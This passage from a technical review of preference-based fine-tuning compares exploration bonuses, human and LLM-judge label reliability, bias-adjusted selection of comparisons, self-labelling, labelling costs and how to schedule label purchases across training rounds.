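For a given reward, making ỹ less likely implies a larger Z(x), and Z(x) is large only if some response to the prompt earns a high reward. Training therefore pushes the policy to act as if a better response than ỹ exists, so it samples other responses. If those are good, the policy improves, and if they are bad, the labels correct it. Xie and colleagues prove that the number of labels XPO needs does not depend explicitly on e^(1/β), though it still grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

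They tested XPO on a Llama-3-8B model over three rounds, with a new set of prompts and fresh responses in each. The table compares it with DPO run in the same way but without the bonus. AlpacaEval figures are length-corrected win rates in per cent.

| Round | AlpacaEval 2.0, DPO | AlpacaEval 2.0, XPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, XPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3 | 22.1 | 19.2 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 23.7 | 24.7 | 20.1 | 23.2 |
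| 3 | 27.3 | 29.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |

XPO was slightly behind plain DPO after one round and about two points ahead after three. The model's score on school mathematics problems was 76.0 with XPO and 72.9 after three rounds of plain DPO. But Xie and colleagues warn that runs with different random seeds can differ by three to four points on both chat benchmarks, so the lead could be due to chance. A model from the pipeline they had adapted, which pairs the best and worst of eight responses instead of using a bonus, scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval and 23.1 on Arena-Hard, and needed four times as many generated responses as XPO. In the tests by Liu, Chen and colleagues, XPO did slightly better than ordinary online training at 1 billion parameters and worse at the larger sizes.

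*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that existing optimistic methods can explore inefficiently because of how they sample responses. It proposes targeting uncertainty about the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. The proof covers a fixed list of responses, without varying the prompt. In that setting, the total shortfall after T labels grows in proportion to T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is close to the square root of T when β is 0.1.

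Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, build the uncertainty into the bonus. They worry that a few unlucky labels will make a policy permanently stop writing a type of response. Their method, DEPO, calculates a spread b for each pair, using the formula from *ActiveDPO* with an added scaling factor and with features from the hidden states of a frozen model instead of gradients. The training objective then includes a bonus of σ(β log(π/π₀) + b) for past responses. This helps most with responses that the policy has become less likely to write. If the implicit reward has fallen to −3 and b is 3, the upward push is 5.5 times as strong as it would be with no spread. If the implicit reward is still zero, the same spread makes the push 5.5 times weaker, because σ flattens out. So the bonus, in the form they use for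 training, does more to bring back neglected responses than to promote new ones. Zhang and colleagues report consistent improvements over strong baselines.

Li, Oh and Li (2025) raise a different objection in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*. Some earlier methods derive their bonus by training the reward model to increase the score that a policy can achieve. Li, Oh and Li prove that, with the usual Kullback-Leibler penalty, this leads to exactly the same policies as using no bonus. The reward model can satisfy the bonus by raising the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, which changes no comparison. With several other penalties, the bonus works against exploration by favouring responses that the reference policy already writes often. The earlier methods avoided this in practice because their code used approximations. XPO's added term meets the new paper's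 condition for optimism.

The general exploratory bonus is a family of terms that meet this condition. One version penalises the probability π(y|x) of responses from the reference policy, and the others penalise it through different functions. Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to responses that the oracle rejected, to avoid making good responses less likely. This pushes the policy away from rejected responses more strongly than DPO alone would.

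They trained two models for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model supplying the preference labels. SELM and VPO also use exploration bonuses. The figures are percentage win rates against the model before training.

| Method | Mistral | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without a bonus | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| General exploratory bonus (three versions) | 79.7 to 81.0 | 74.3 to 75.0 |

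The older bonuses beat plain DPO in three cases out of six, which is what chance would give. The new bonus beat it in all six, but by only 1.2 to 2.6 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, its three versions scored between 24.9% and 28.3% with the Llama model, compared with 25.7% for DPO. The share of distinct words and phrases in the sampled text, a measure of its variety, barely changed.

The gains were larger on problems that the model rarely solved. Li and colleagues took about 17,000 mathematics problems and removed the roughly 5,000 that Qwen2.5-7B could answer correctly within two attempts. They trained on the remaining 12,000, pairing a correct answer with a wrong one, and measured how often at least one of sixteen attempts at a test problem was right. Plain DPO scored 57.8% on OlympiadBench and 23.2% on the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. The three versions of the bonus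 scored 64.6% to 65.8% on OlympiadBench and 28.2% to 29.5% on the AIME. Counting the best of sixteen attempts favours a policy that gives varied answers, so the improvement in a single answer may be smaller. A bonus should also help most on hard problems like these, because ordinary sampling seldom produces a correct answer for the oracle to prefer.

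## Does the advantage survive real annotators, biased judges and full costs?

Nearly all the label savings described so far were measured with a model or simulator that applies one standard to every comparison. People change their minds, disagree with one another and take longer over some comparisons than others. Model judges are cheaper and more consistent, but they have biases that may show up in a selected sample even if they don't in a random one. Counting labels also leaves out the compute needed to generate and score the candidates that nobody labels.

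### Human labels on close comparisons

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small direct test of whether people label close comparisons less reliably. Ten people compared responses to their own ChatGPT queries, then repeated 75 of those judgements three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response again in 73.9% of the 46 comparisons where they had first called it "much better", and in 58.6% of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". The gap is about 1.4 standard errors, so it is weak evidence on its own. The researchers still dropped every slight preference from their reward model's data, which left 291 of 821 judgements.

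When annotators disagree, often one sees a difference and the other doesn't. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which a trained group and an outside group judged the same 209 pairs and could call a tie. The groups agreed on 70% of the pairs and chose opposite winners on 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group chose a winner and the other called a tie. An interface that forces a choice would turn many of those ties into arbitrary labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotations carry no signal because the annotator had no preference to report.

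But people also disagree about pairs that look clear to at least one of them. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators. On about 39% of pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. A reward model trained without annotator identities will score many of these pairs as near-ties, so a smallest-margin rule would keep selecting similar pairs.

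### Information per hour

Close comparisons may also take longer, which matters if annotators are paid by the hour. Psychologists often describe a choice as noisy evidence that builds up until it reaches a threshold. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a version of this model in which choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the average decision time is proportional to

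tanh(m/2) / (m/2)

where m is the true margin. Weak preferences give slow, inconsistent choices. Combining this formula with the Fisher information p(1 − p) shows how much of the classical advantage of near-ties is left once time counts. All values are relative to a tie.

| True margin | Information per label | Decision time | Information per unit of decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
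| 1 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

A tie gives 5.5 times as much information per label as a comparison with a margin of 3, and 3.3 times as much per second of deciding. Annotators also have to read both responses, which takes about as long whatever the margin. If reading accounts for 80% of the time spent on a tie, the ratio per second of total time rises to about 5.1. So slower decisions alone don't cancel the advantage of labeling near-ties. Unreliable labels are a bigger threat to it, because the calculation assumes that annotators make only the mistakes the Bradley-Terry formula predicts.

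Reading probably takes most of the annotators' time. Annotators for *HREF* (2024) spent about 180 seconds on each comparison. For a task with difficult queries and long responses, *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports 419 seconds for a plain choice between two responses. Asking annotators to also mark the passages they liked and disliked raised this to only 455 seconds, and each annotated comparison then yielded an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one. Those pairs overlap, so they aren't worth ten separate labels, but a developer with expensive annotators may gain more by asking for extra detail than by choosing comparisons carefully.

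Faster decisions tend to be clearer ones, as *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes, so response times could in principle show which preferences are strong. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) found that this worked in simulations but not on MultiPref, perhaps because annotators there also had to fill in categories and justifications. Agreement among the four annotators was a better signal. Using it raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points, and a model trained with it matched the standard one with about 30% fewer pairs. However, measuring agreement takes several labels per pair, so using fewer pairs may not reduce the total number of labels.

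### Sending people the comparisons a model gets wrong

When human labels are scarce, a developer can have a model label every comparison and ask people to correct its mistakes. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) first has GPT-4o label the comparisons and trains a reward model on those labels. It keeps the labels that the reward model strongly agrees with and automatically reverses the ones that the reward model strongly disagrees with. People label comparisons from the uncertain range in between. The next reward model is trained on several copies of each human label and on the GPT-4o labels that seem most reliable.

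With human labels on 6% of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. Policies trained with DPO on the resulting labels had a win rate of 58.1%, compared with 52.5% when people labelled the same number of random comparisons and 55.7% when human labels covered the whole dataset. On Reddit summaries, the win rates were 62.3%, 59.8% and 60.2%, respectively.

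These results are weaker evidence for targeted human labels than they seem, because Xu and colleagues first altered the labels, making them more consistent than the annotators had been. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of one dataset and 20% of the other. They explain that annotators' errors are mixed in with the hard comparisons their method selects, and would otherwise spread from round to round. Policies trained on the altered labels did better than those trained on the originals, which suggests that the reversals corrected more mistakes than they introduced.

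Selection may also have contributed little to the gain. In a version that began with labels from GPT-4o mini, accuracy on the helpful-and-harmless data rose from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds. When Xu and colleagues kept the targeted human labels but stopped duplicating them and discarding doubtful model labels, accuracy rose only to 75.8%. Their random baseline appears to use neither step, so its worse result can't be attributed to the choice of comparisons. The one-third saving reported by Melo and colleagues is still better evidence for selection with human labels because they used the original annotations, though they measured the saving in labels, not hours.

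### Errors that stop cancelling

Model judges have become more reliable, but they are still biased. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares eight judges and finds that a small Qwen model changed 32% of its verdicts when the two responses swapped places. MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger model, still changed 14.7%. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that this position bias varies with the quality gap between the responses, so selecting pairs by predicted margin also changes how much bias gets into the labels.

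Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much a panel helps. Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the formula used in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* gives only 82%.

Selection creates a further problem, which is the subject of work by Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*. Let q be the judge's probability of preferring the first response, p the probability for the human population, and z the difference between the two responses' features. The judge's labels pull the reward model away from human preferences to the extent that

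average of (q − p) z

differs from zero. The average is over the labelled comparisons, so it depends on which ones the acquisition rule selects.

Suppose a judge overestimates the more detailed response's chance of winning by 10 percentage points on coding prompts and underestimates it by 10 points in casual conversation. In a pool with equal numbers of each, a random sample has an average error of zero, and the reward model learns roughly the right value for detail. If the acquisition rule picks 80% coding prompts, the average error is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points, and the reward model learns to overvalue detail. Checking the judge against people on a random sample could miss this problem, because the errors cancel out in that sample.

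### Separating human preferences from the judge's bias

Du and colleagues estimate the judge's bias and the human reward together. Human labels follow the linear model from the section on uncertainty, and the judge's labels have an extra term:

human: p = σ( ηᵀz ), judge: q = σ( ηᵀz + aᵀw )

The features w describe circumstances in which the judge may deviate from people, such as the order of the responses, and a is a list of unknown weights. A small set of human labels helps separate η from a.

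A judge's label can look informative about η when it really reflects a. Write A for the Fisher information about η, D for the information about a, and C for the overlap between the two. The information about human preferences that is left after estimating the bias is

A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ

As a simple example, suppose the judge may favour whichever response comes first. The only reward feature is whether a response cites a source, and exactly one response in each pair does. With 100 judge labels, no human labels and probabilities near 50%, A and D are both 25.

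| Pairs with the cited response first | Apparent information | Lost to the bias | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 75 | 25 | 6.25 | 18.75 |
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

In the last row, a judge that favors citations and a judge that favors the first response would give the same labels. A D-optimal rule that ignores the bias treats all three rows the same. Swapping the order of the responses fixes this case, but it can't remove a preference for length or a confident tone.

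Du and colleagues propose nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), which selects comparisons using the information that is left and weights errors in η by how much they would change the policy. For large samples and a correct bias model, they prove that the quantity NAOD minimises is a lower bound on any estimator's worst-case policy error over nearby parameter values, and they construct an estimator that reaches this bound.

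### Seventeen judges on Chatbot Arena

To test NAOD, Du and colleagues used 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, together with stored verdicts from 17 judges. They tried 15 budgets, combining 32 to 512 human labels with 256 to 1,024 judge labels, and repeated each on 15 random splits of the data. The rules differed only in which comparisons they sent to the judge. Regret here measures how far the policy implied by the learned reward is from the policy implied by a reward fitted to separate human votes. Accuracy is the share of held-out human votes predicted correctly.

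| Rule | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82 |
| Human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84 |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22 |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.10 |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19 |
| Matched design without bias adjustment | 2.81 | 58.21 |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27 |

NAOD's regret was 29.1% lower than that of the matched design, which uses the same estimator and policy weighting but selects comparisons by apparent information, and 59% lower than with random selection. Accuracy was only 0.05 points higher than with random selection, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.17. However, accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses 50%, so the probabilities can improve without changing it. Du and colleagues calculated the policies from fitted rewards and did not fine-tune a language model, so it is unclear whether users would notice the lower regret.

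Entropy, which picks the comparisons with the least predictable outcomes, did worse than random selection and collecting no new labels. One likely reason is that the reward in this test had only two features. Responses with nearly equal scores then often have nearly equal features, so comparing them gives little information about the weights.

The advantage over the matched design was largest when labels were scarce, at 50.1% with 32 human and 256 judge labels, compared with 15.3% with 128 human and 1,024 judge labels. At the two largest combined budgets, the ordinary D-optimal rule had slightly lower regret than NAOD, although both differences were within the noise. The budgets also leave out 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels, about 17 times the largest human budget in the test. Du and colleagues used these to learn the features and the bias model. Every rule shared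 this data, so the comparison between rules is fair, but a developer without such data would have to pay for it.

Which rule performs better can depend on the quality of the bias model. In a simulation with 960 human and 960 judge labels, Du and colleagues varied the amount of earlier data used to learn the bias. The table shows NAOD's policy error minus the matched design's, with the difference multiplied by 960.

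| Earlier human–judge pairs | Difference in error |
|---|---|
| 240 | +1.59 |
| 480 | +0.77 |
| 960 | −0.04 |
| 1,920 | −0.45 |

With little earlier data, NAOD did worse, because it selected comparisons that would have been safe only if its estimate of the bias had been right. But leaving bias out of the model raised the scaled error from 0.70 to 27.6 in another simulation. Adding one unnecessary bias feature raised it only to 0.76, while a model flexible enough to explain any verdict as bias raised it to 4.0, because the judge's labels then gave no information about people's preferences.

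### Dividing labels between an oracle and the policy

*CoAct* goes further than using a cheap judge by letting the policy label some of its own comparisons. The policy answers each problem eight times. A response with the most common final answer becomes the preferred one, and a response with the least common becomes the rejected one. If at least four or five of the eight answers agree, depending on the dataset, the comparison can go into training without a check.

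The oracle labels 300 comparisons per round. Half are those on which the policy's answers agree least. The other half are meant to catch confident mistakes, and come from problems on which the policy's answers agree but the model's hidden states are far from those for any problem the oracle has already confirmed. By the fourth round on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 82.6% of the labels this second rule selected were wrong, compared with 70.4% when selecting the least consistent answers in the same group. The policy also writes new problems modelled on those it has solved correctly, and labels them in the same way.

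The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy after four rounds, in per cent. The strongest competing rule combines entropy with predicted margin.

| Version | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Random selection | 34.6 | 12.1 | 9.6 |
| Strongest competing rule | 39.4 | 13.1 | 14.9 |
| *CoAct*, oracle labels only | 36.4 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| *CoAct*, with self-labels | 41.2 | 12.1 | 15.2 |
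| *CoAct*, with self-labels and new problems | 43.6 | 14.5 | 16.0 |

With oracle labels only, *CoAct* did worse than the strongest competing rule on all three datasets. Its final lead came from the extra self-labelled data, which roughly tripled the 300 comparisons per round on GSM8K. Qwen3-4B, which already solved 88.4% of GSM8K, finished at 94.8% with the full method and 93.6% with random selection. Self-labelling can also hurt accuracy early on. After one round on MATH, Llama-3-8B scored 8.5% with *CoAct* and 11.4% with random selection, probably because the model's own answers were still too poor to learn from.

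GPT-5, rather than people, supplied the labels in these experiments. It was given the correct solution, but results were similar when it judged without one. The method also needs problems with a definite final answer, because it relies on finding the most common answer among the replies, and eight good replies to a request for advice would not have one.

A formula in *CoAct* estimates what noisy self-labels are worth. If the oracle supplies N labels and the policy supplies M labels with error rate ε, the total is worth about

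N + M (1 − 2ε)²

clean labels. In the first round on GSM8K, GPT-5 agreed with about 80% of the constructed labels and the training set had 865 comparisons. The 565 that the oracle had not labelled were therefore worth about 200 clean ones. At an error rate of 40%, they would have been worth 23. The formula assumes that errors strike at random. A policy that gives the same wrong answer eight times makes systematic errors, which add up instead of averaging out.

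### A break-even calculation

Selection pays for itself when the labels it saves cost more than the extra work. The full cost of a method is

labels × price per label + candidates × (cost of generating + cost of scoring) + rounds × cost of training

Suppose random selection needs 10,000 labels to reach a target and active selection needs 7,000, a reduction close to what Melo and colleagues found with human labels. Suppose also that active selection considers 16 candidates per label, the ratio Muldrew and colleagues used, and retrains seven times instead of once.

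| Item | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Generating comparisons, at $0.002 each | $20 | $224 |
| Scoring them, at $0.0005 each | $0 | $56 |
| Training, at $100 a round | $100 | $700 |
| Total before labels | $120 | $980 |

Active selection costs $860 more before labeling begins but saves 3,000 labels, so it breaks even at about $0.29 per label. That price is within the $0.10 to $0.70 range that *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives for human comparisons, but far above the roughly $0.001 that a GPT-5.2 label cost in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech classification.

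| Oracle | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, $0.005 per label | $170 | $1,015 |
| Annotator, $0.50 per label | $5,120 | $4,480 |
| Annotator, if selected comparisons take 20% longer | $5,120 | $5,180 |
| Specialist, $5 per label | $50,120 | $35,980 |

With ordinary annotators, a 30% saving in labels becomes a 12.5% saving in money, and it disappears if the selected comparisons take a fifth longer to judge. If they take 43% longer, active selection can't break even at any price per label, because 7,000 slow labels cost as much as 10,000 ordinary ones. With a cheap judge, even a much larger saving in labels would not cover the overhead. Oh and colleagues measured a roughly twentyfold slowdown, so the overhead can also be far higher than in this example.

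The result is even more sensitive to label quality. Suppose the 7,000 figure came from a simulation in which 20% of labels were wrong under either method, but real annotators mislabel 25% of the selected comparisons. By the formula from *CoAct*, each selected label is then worth (0.5/0.6)², or 69%, of what the simulation assumed. Active selection would need about 10,080 labels, slightly more than random selection needs.

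Learning a judge's biases can also use up the saving. A developer who buys 3,000 extra labels for this spends as much as selection would save on a single dataset. The cost is easier to justify if the same bias model can be reused for several datasets, provided the judge and the kinds of prompt stay similar.

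## When to buy labels during preference training

A developer who can afford 30,000 labels might buy most of them in the first round, spread them evenly over several rounds, save most for the end, or buy a few at a time throughout training. Buying early improves the policy that generates all later responses, so the remaining labels cover better responses. If the developer waits, a model trained on more labels can select the comparisons, and the responses compared will be more like those of the finished policy.

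The two arguments overlap more than they seem to. Both depend on one label arriving in time to influence where another goes. If three rounds use n₁, n₂ and n₃ labels, and N is the total, the average label comes after

( N² − n₁² − n₂² − n₃² ) / 2N

labels from earlier rounds. The table applies this to three schedules and to buying one label at a time.

| Schedule | Labels per round | Labels bought before any feedback | Average number of earlier labels |
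|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 15,000 | 9,167 |
| Even | 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Rising | 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 5,000 | 9,167 |
| Continuous | 1 at a time | 1 | about 15,000 |

The falling and rising schedules tie because the formula ignores the order of the rounds. The rising schedule buys fewer labels before any are available to guide the selection, but a model trained on only 15,000 labels then selects the comparisons for the large final round. Whether to buy most labels early or late therefore depends on factors the formula omits, namely whether the first labels improve the model more than later ones, how quickly old comparisons go out of date, and whether a poor start does lasting damage.

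### The first batch

Acquisition rules have the least to work with at the very start. After the first 128 labels, all four methods that Muldrew and colleagues tested had win rates of 67% or 68% on film reviews and 51% to 53% on Reddit summaries. They explain that the untrained model knows nothing yet about the oracle's preferences. With every implicit reward still at zero, ranking by margin gives an arbitrary order, whether the rule favours large margins or small ones. (Entropy doesn't need implicit rewards and could have helped from the start, but it didn't.)

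The first batch of labels still improved the policy a lot. On film reviews, the policy is compared with its own starting point, so its win rate began at 50%, and 128 random labels raised it by 17 points. The next 128 labels added 9 points when chosen at random and 14 when chosen for large margins.

Whether anything better than random selection is possible at this stage depends on what the developer already has.

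| Available before the first label | What can choose the first batch |
|---|---|
| An untrained policy and nothing else | Random selection |
| Fixed features of the prompts and responses | Rules based on diversity or optimal design |
| Older preference labels on similar prompts | Rules based on margin or spread |
| Labels from a model judge | Rules based on a reward model trained on those labels |

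Yang and colleagues were in the third position, with 10,000 older labels. Xu and colleagues were in the fourth, because GPT-4o had labelled every comparison before people saw any. An ensemble alone doesn't remove the problem, since its untrained networks will disagree mostly because they started from different random weights.

In image classification, the choice of first batch can greatly affect accuracy. *PT4AL* (2022) tested first batches of 1,000 labels on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Over 20 random draws, accuracy averaged 47.5% and ranged from 43.1% to 53.7%. Its method first trains a network on a task whose answers come from the images themselves, then draws the first batch from the tenth of images on which that network does worst. This gave significantly higher average accuracy and less variation than random draws. *Making Your First Choice* (2022) also beat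 random selection by a large margin, on three medical and two everyday image datasets, with a first batch that covered many classes and included images that are hard to tell apart.

Part of that benefit won't carry over to comparisons. A random first batch of photographs can miss a class or contain very little of it. A comparison has only two possible labels, and shuffling the order of the responses makes them equally common. A random batch of comparisons can still miss a rare kind of prompt.

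One task in *Learning to Sample* (Shao, Wang and Liu, 2019) was to decide whether two entries in a voter register refer to the same person, which is true of about one pair in 421. Each method used 1,000 labels over 20 rounds. Random selection and uncertainty sampling both scored zero on the F-measure, which combines the share of true matches found with the share of reported matches that are correct. Diversity sampling, which draws evenly from different regions of the data, scored 0.875. A random first round of 50 labels has about a one in nine chance of including a match, and a model trained without any matches has no basis for being uncertain about one.

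A diverse first batch therefore makes sense if the developer cares about rare prompts, such as those in a less common language or on a sensitive subject. Random selection should work nearly as well for ordinary prompts, especially if Oh and colleagues are right that a modern policy's own responses already vary enough.

Choosing the first examples well may also help only briefly. In *ActiveLLM* (2024), GPT-4 picked the first 50 sentences for a sentiment classifier, and uncertainty sampling then picked 25 at a time up to 300. This beat uncertainty sampling from a cold start only until about 100 labels, when performance levelled off. A developer buying tens of thousands of labels has much less to gain from choosing the first few hundred carefully.

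### Rising, even and falling rounds

Most iterative methods split the labels evenly between rounds. Yang and colleagues compared this with rising and falling schedules, using three rounds of the smallest-margin rule with LLaMA-3-8B. The rising schedule used 5,000, 10,000 and then 15,000 prompts, the falling schedule reversed this order, and the even schedule used 10,000 each round. Each round continued training from the previous round's policy. Yang and colleagues describe every schedule as training on 30,000 examples, which implies one labelled pair per prompt, although their other three-round experiment labelled pairs for only half the prompts.

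The table gives win rates against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent, with PairRM again supplying the labels.

| Schedule | Judged by PairRM | Judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 19.06 | 12.05 |
| Even | 19.57 | 13.11 |
| Falling | 19.41 | 13.49 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that it is best to buy more labels in the early rounds. They explain that the policy trained in earlier rounds generates the later responses, so a better policy early on leads to better training data afterwards.

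The results support only part of this. The even schedule scored 0.16 points higher than the falling one when judged by PairRM, but 0.38 points lower when judged by GPT-4. The rising schedule scored worst with both evaluators, so the experiment is mainly evidence against saving labels for the end.

Even that evidence is weak. Yang and colleagues report one figure per schedule, with no error bars. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a win rate of 13% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Comparing policies on the same prompts makes the differences somewhat more precise, but the largest difference is only 1.44 points. The policy had also already trained on 10,000 preference labels. Without that training, a small first round might have hurt the policy more, or updating it before half the budget was spent might have helped more.

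### The case for growing rounds

*Spend Wisely* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for the schedule that came last. It studies a model that repeatedly generates examples, keeps the ones a verifier accepts, and trains on them. In the simplest case, the model draws numbers from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance σ². The verifier accepts a number x with probability exp(−x²/2κ²), which favours numbers near zero, and the mean of the accepted numbers becomes the new θ.

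Each round multiplies the centre's distance from zero by κ²/(σ² + κ²) and adds some sampling error. Later rounds shrink that error by the same factor, so mistakes from early rounds have mostly faded by the end, while those from the last round remain in full. The best number of examples in round t is therefore proportional to

(1 + σ²/κ²)^t

If σ equals κ, each round should be twice as large as the one before. With 30,000 examples over three rounds, this means rounds of about 4,300, 8,600 and 17,100. The rising schedule of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 would give a final error variance 2% above the minimum. The variance would be 29% above the minimum with the even schedule and 124% above it with the falling one.

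For a more general class of models, Yang, Feng and colleagues prove that rounds of constant size can leave a gap that never closes, because sampling noise keeps disturbing the model. Rounds that grow in size avoid this, and they also did better than constant ones in the team's experiments on image denoising and mathematical reasoning.

In these examples, the verifier already defines a good answer, so a small first round loses precision but no information about the goal. Preference-based fine-tuning is different because the policy learns the goal from the labels. The argument for growing rounds also assumes that each round's data replaces the last round's. If a developer retrains on every label collected so far, as Muldrew and colleagues did, errors from the first round don't fade in this way, and the reason for growing rounds largely disappears. The LLaMA-3 experiment continued training from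 one round to the next, which is closer to the theory, but the rising schedule still came last. Each schedule was run only once, so this could be chance.

### Falling label rates in games and simulated robots

The falling schedule has a long history. Christiano and colleagues bought a quarter of their robotics comparisons before training, using clips from a policy with random weights. After T frames of training, they bought labels at a rate proportional to

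2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

which halves the rate after two million frames. For Atari games they bought 500 of the 5,500 labels at the start and used five million in place of two million. Over a run of 50 million frames, that formula places about half of all the labels in the first fifth of training.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" aimed for a good reward model from the start but also needed to keep correcting it as the policy reached new situations. On Atari, it trained the reward model on the first 500 labels before the policy began learning, since a policy that follows an untrained reward model may learn bad behavior it can't unlearn. It trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so by the end of a run with 5,500, the reward model no longer used the earliest ones, which had got the policy started.

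When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels before training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. A language model that has been through supervised fine-tuning starts out much better than a game-playing policy that acts at random, so early labels on its responses should stay useful for longer.

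Christiano and colleagues did not compare their falling rate with a constant one. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning control tasks from preferences, and also tested a rising rate. All three schedules used the same total number of labels, but the first batch was twice the usual size with the falling rate and half the usual size with the rising one. Over ten runs per schedule with error-free simulated labels, neither the falling nor the rising rate gave a big gain over the constant rate in most of the tasks, which involved walking robots and robot arms. Lee and colleagues describe both as less effective than the constant rate and suggest trying schedules that adapt during training.

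The tested method may have made the schedule matter less. Before asking for any labels, it trains the policy to produce varied behaviour, so even the first comparisons are informative. It also rescores all the policy's past experience each time the reward model changes, which limits the damage from early mistakes. The choice of comparisons did matter under this method, since selecting uncertain ones beat selecting at random on a four-legged walking task.

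Shao and colleagues compared an even schedule with one that falls much more steeply, halving the number of labels each round, so that the first three rounds use seven-eighths of the budget. They report that the even schedule did better in almost every case. Their detailed results for record matching are more mixed. Across 24 combinations of dataset and budget, the even schedule did better in 14, the falling one did better in 7, and they tied in 3. Six of the falling schedule's seven wins came at budgets of 0.5% of the dataset or less. In the voter-register task with 1,000 labels, the falling schedule scored 0.571 and the even one 0.324. With a small budget, it can help to buy enough labels at once to train a usable model. With a larger budget, an even schedule leaves more labels for comparisons chosen using that model.

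### How long a round should be

Shorter rounds let more labels benefit from earlier ones, but the returns diminish quickly. By the count at the start of this section, k equal rounds achieve 1 − 1/k of what continuous labelling would, so two rounds achieve half, three two-thirds and ten 90%.

A similar result holds for dueling bandits, the theory of finding the best option from pairwise comparisons. A comparison with a true margin of m takes very roughly 16/m² labels to settle. Suppose the developer collects 16 labels for every comparison, drops the comparisons that are settled, and raises the total for each of the others to 64, then 256, then 1,024. These four rounds settle comparisons with margins as small as about 0.125. Because the total quadruples each round, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels per comparison. Checking after every label would take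 up to 1,024 steps and would reduce the labels used on any one comparison by at most about three-quarters. This reasoning assumes a fixed list of responses, but a policy in training keeps generating new ones. That is a separate reason for short rounds, and it is probably part of why Asghari and colleagues got better results with online updating than with periodic retraining.

Muldrew and colleagues expect smaller batches and more frequent updates to favour active selection, but their main training method makes frequent updates computationally demanding. Each round restarts from the original weights and makes 50 passes over all the labels so far. Six rounds on film reviews process 134,400 labelled examples, while training once on the final 768 labels would process 38,400. With k equal rounds, restarting takes (k + 1)/2 times as much computation as training once at the end, so a developer who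 restarts has good reason to use a few large rounds. Muldrew and colleagues also used a version that took one gradient step on each new batch, which processed only 768 examples in total.

Restarting can be worth the extra training because every label counts equally in the final policy, and the new run doesn't inherit anything wrong that the policy learned from a small first batch. Continuing gives the latest labels more influence and risks overwriting what the policy learned from earlier ones. However, many of the labels in a restarted run are for responses from earlier policies. These labels are still valid judgements, but they give less information about the current policy's mistakes.

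With human annotators, practical constraints may determine how often labels are collected, which may explain the weekly batches that Yang and colleagues report for LLaMA-2 and Claude. A team of 40 people who spend three minutes on each comparison would finish a batch of 128 in under ten minutes and then have to wait for the next. In a week of 30 working hours, the same team would label 24,000 comparisons, nearly as many as Yang and colleagues used in all three rounds of their schedule experiment. A weekly cycle keeps annotators busy, but tens of thousands of comparisons can be selected using one model before it is trained on any of them.

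One way around this is to overlap the rounds, so that while the team labels one batch, the system trains on the previous batch and chooses the next. Each choice then misses the most recent round of labels. With 30,000 labels in ten overlapping rounds, the average comparison would still be chosen using 10,800 earlier labels, compared with 10,000 for three rounds without overlap. Christiano and colleagues ran labelling, reward-model training and policy training at the same time. Their contractors worked at uneven rates, which may have concentrated labels on narrow parts of a game. The researchers list this as one possible reason why human labels were sometimes less effective than simulated ones.

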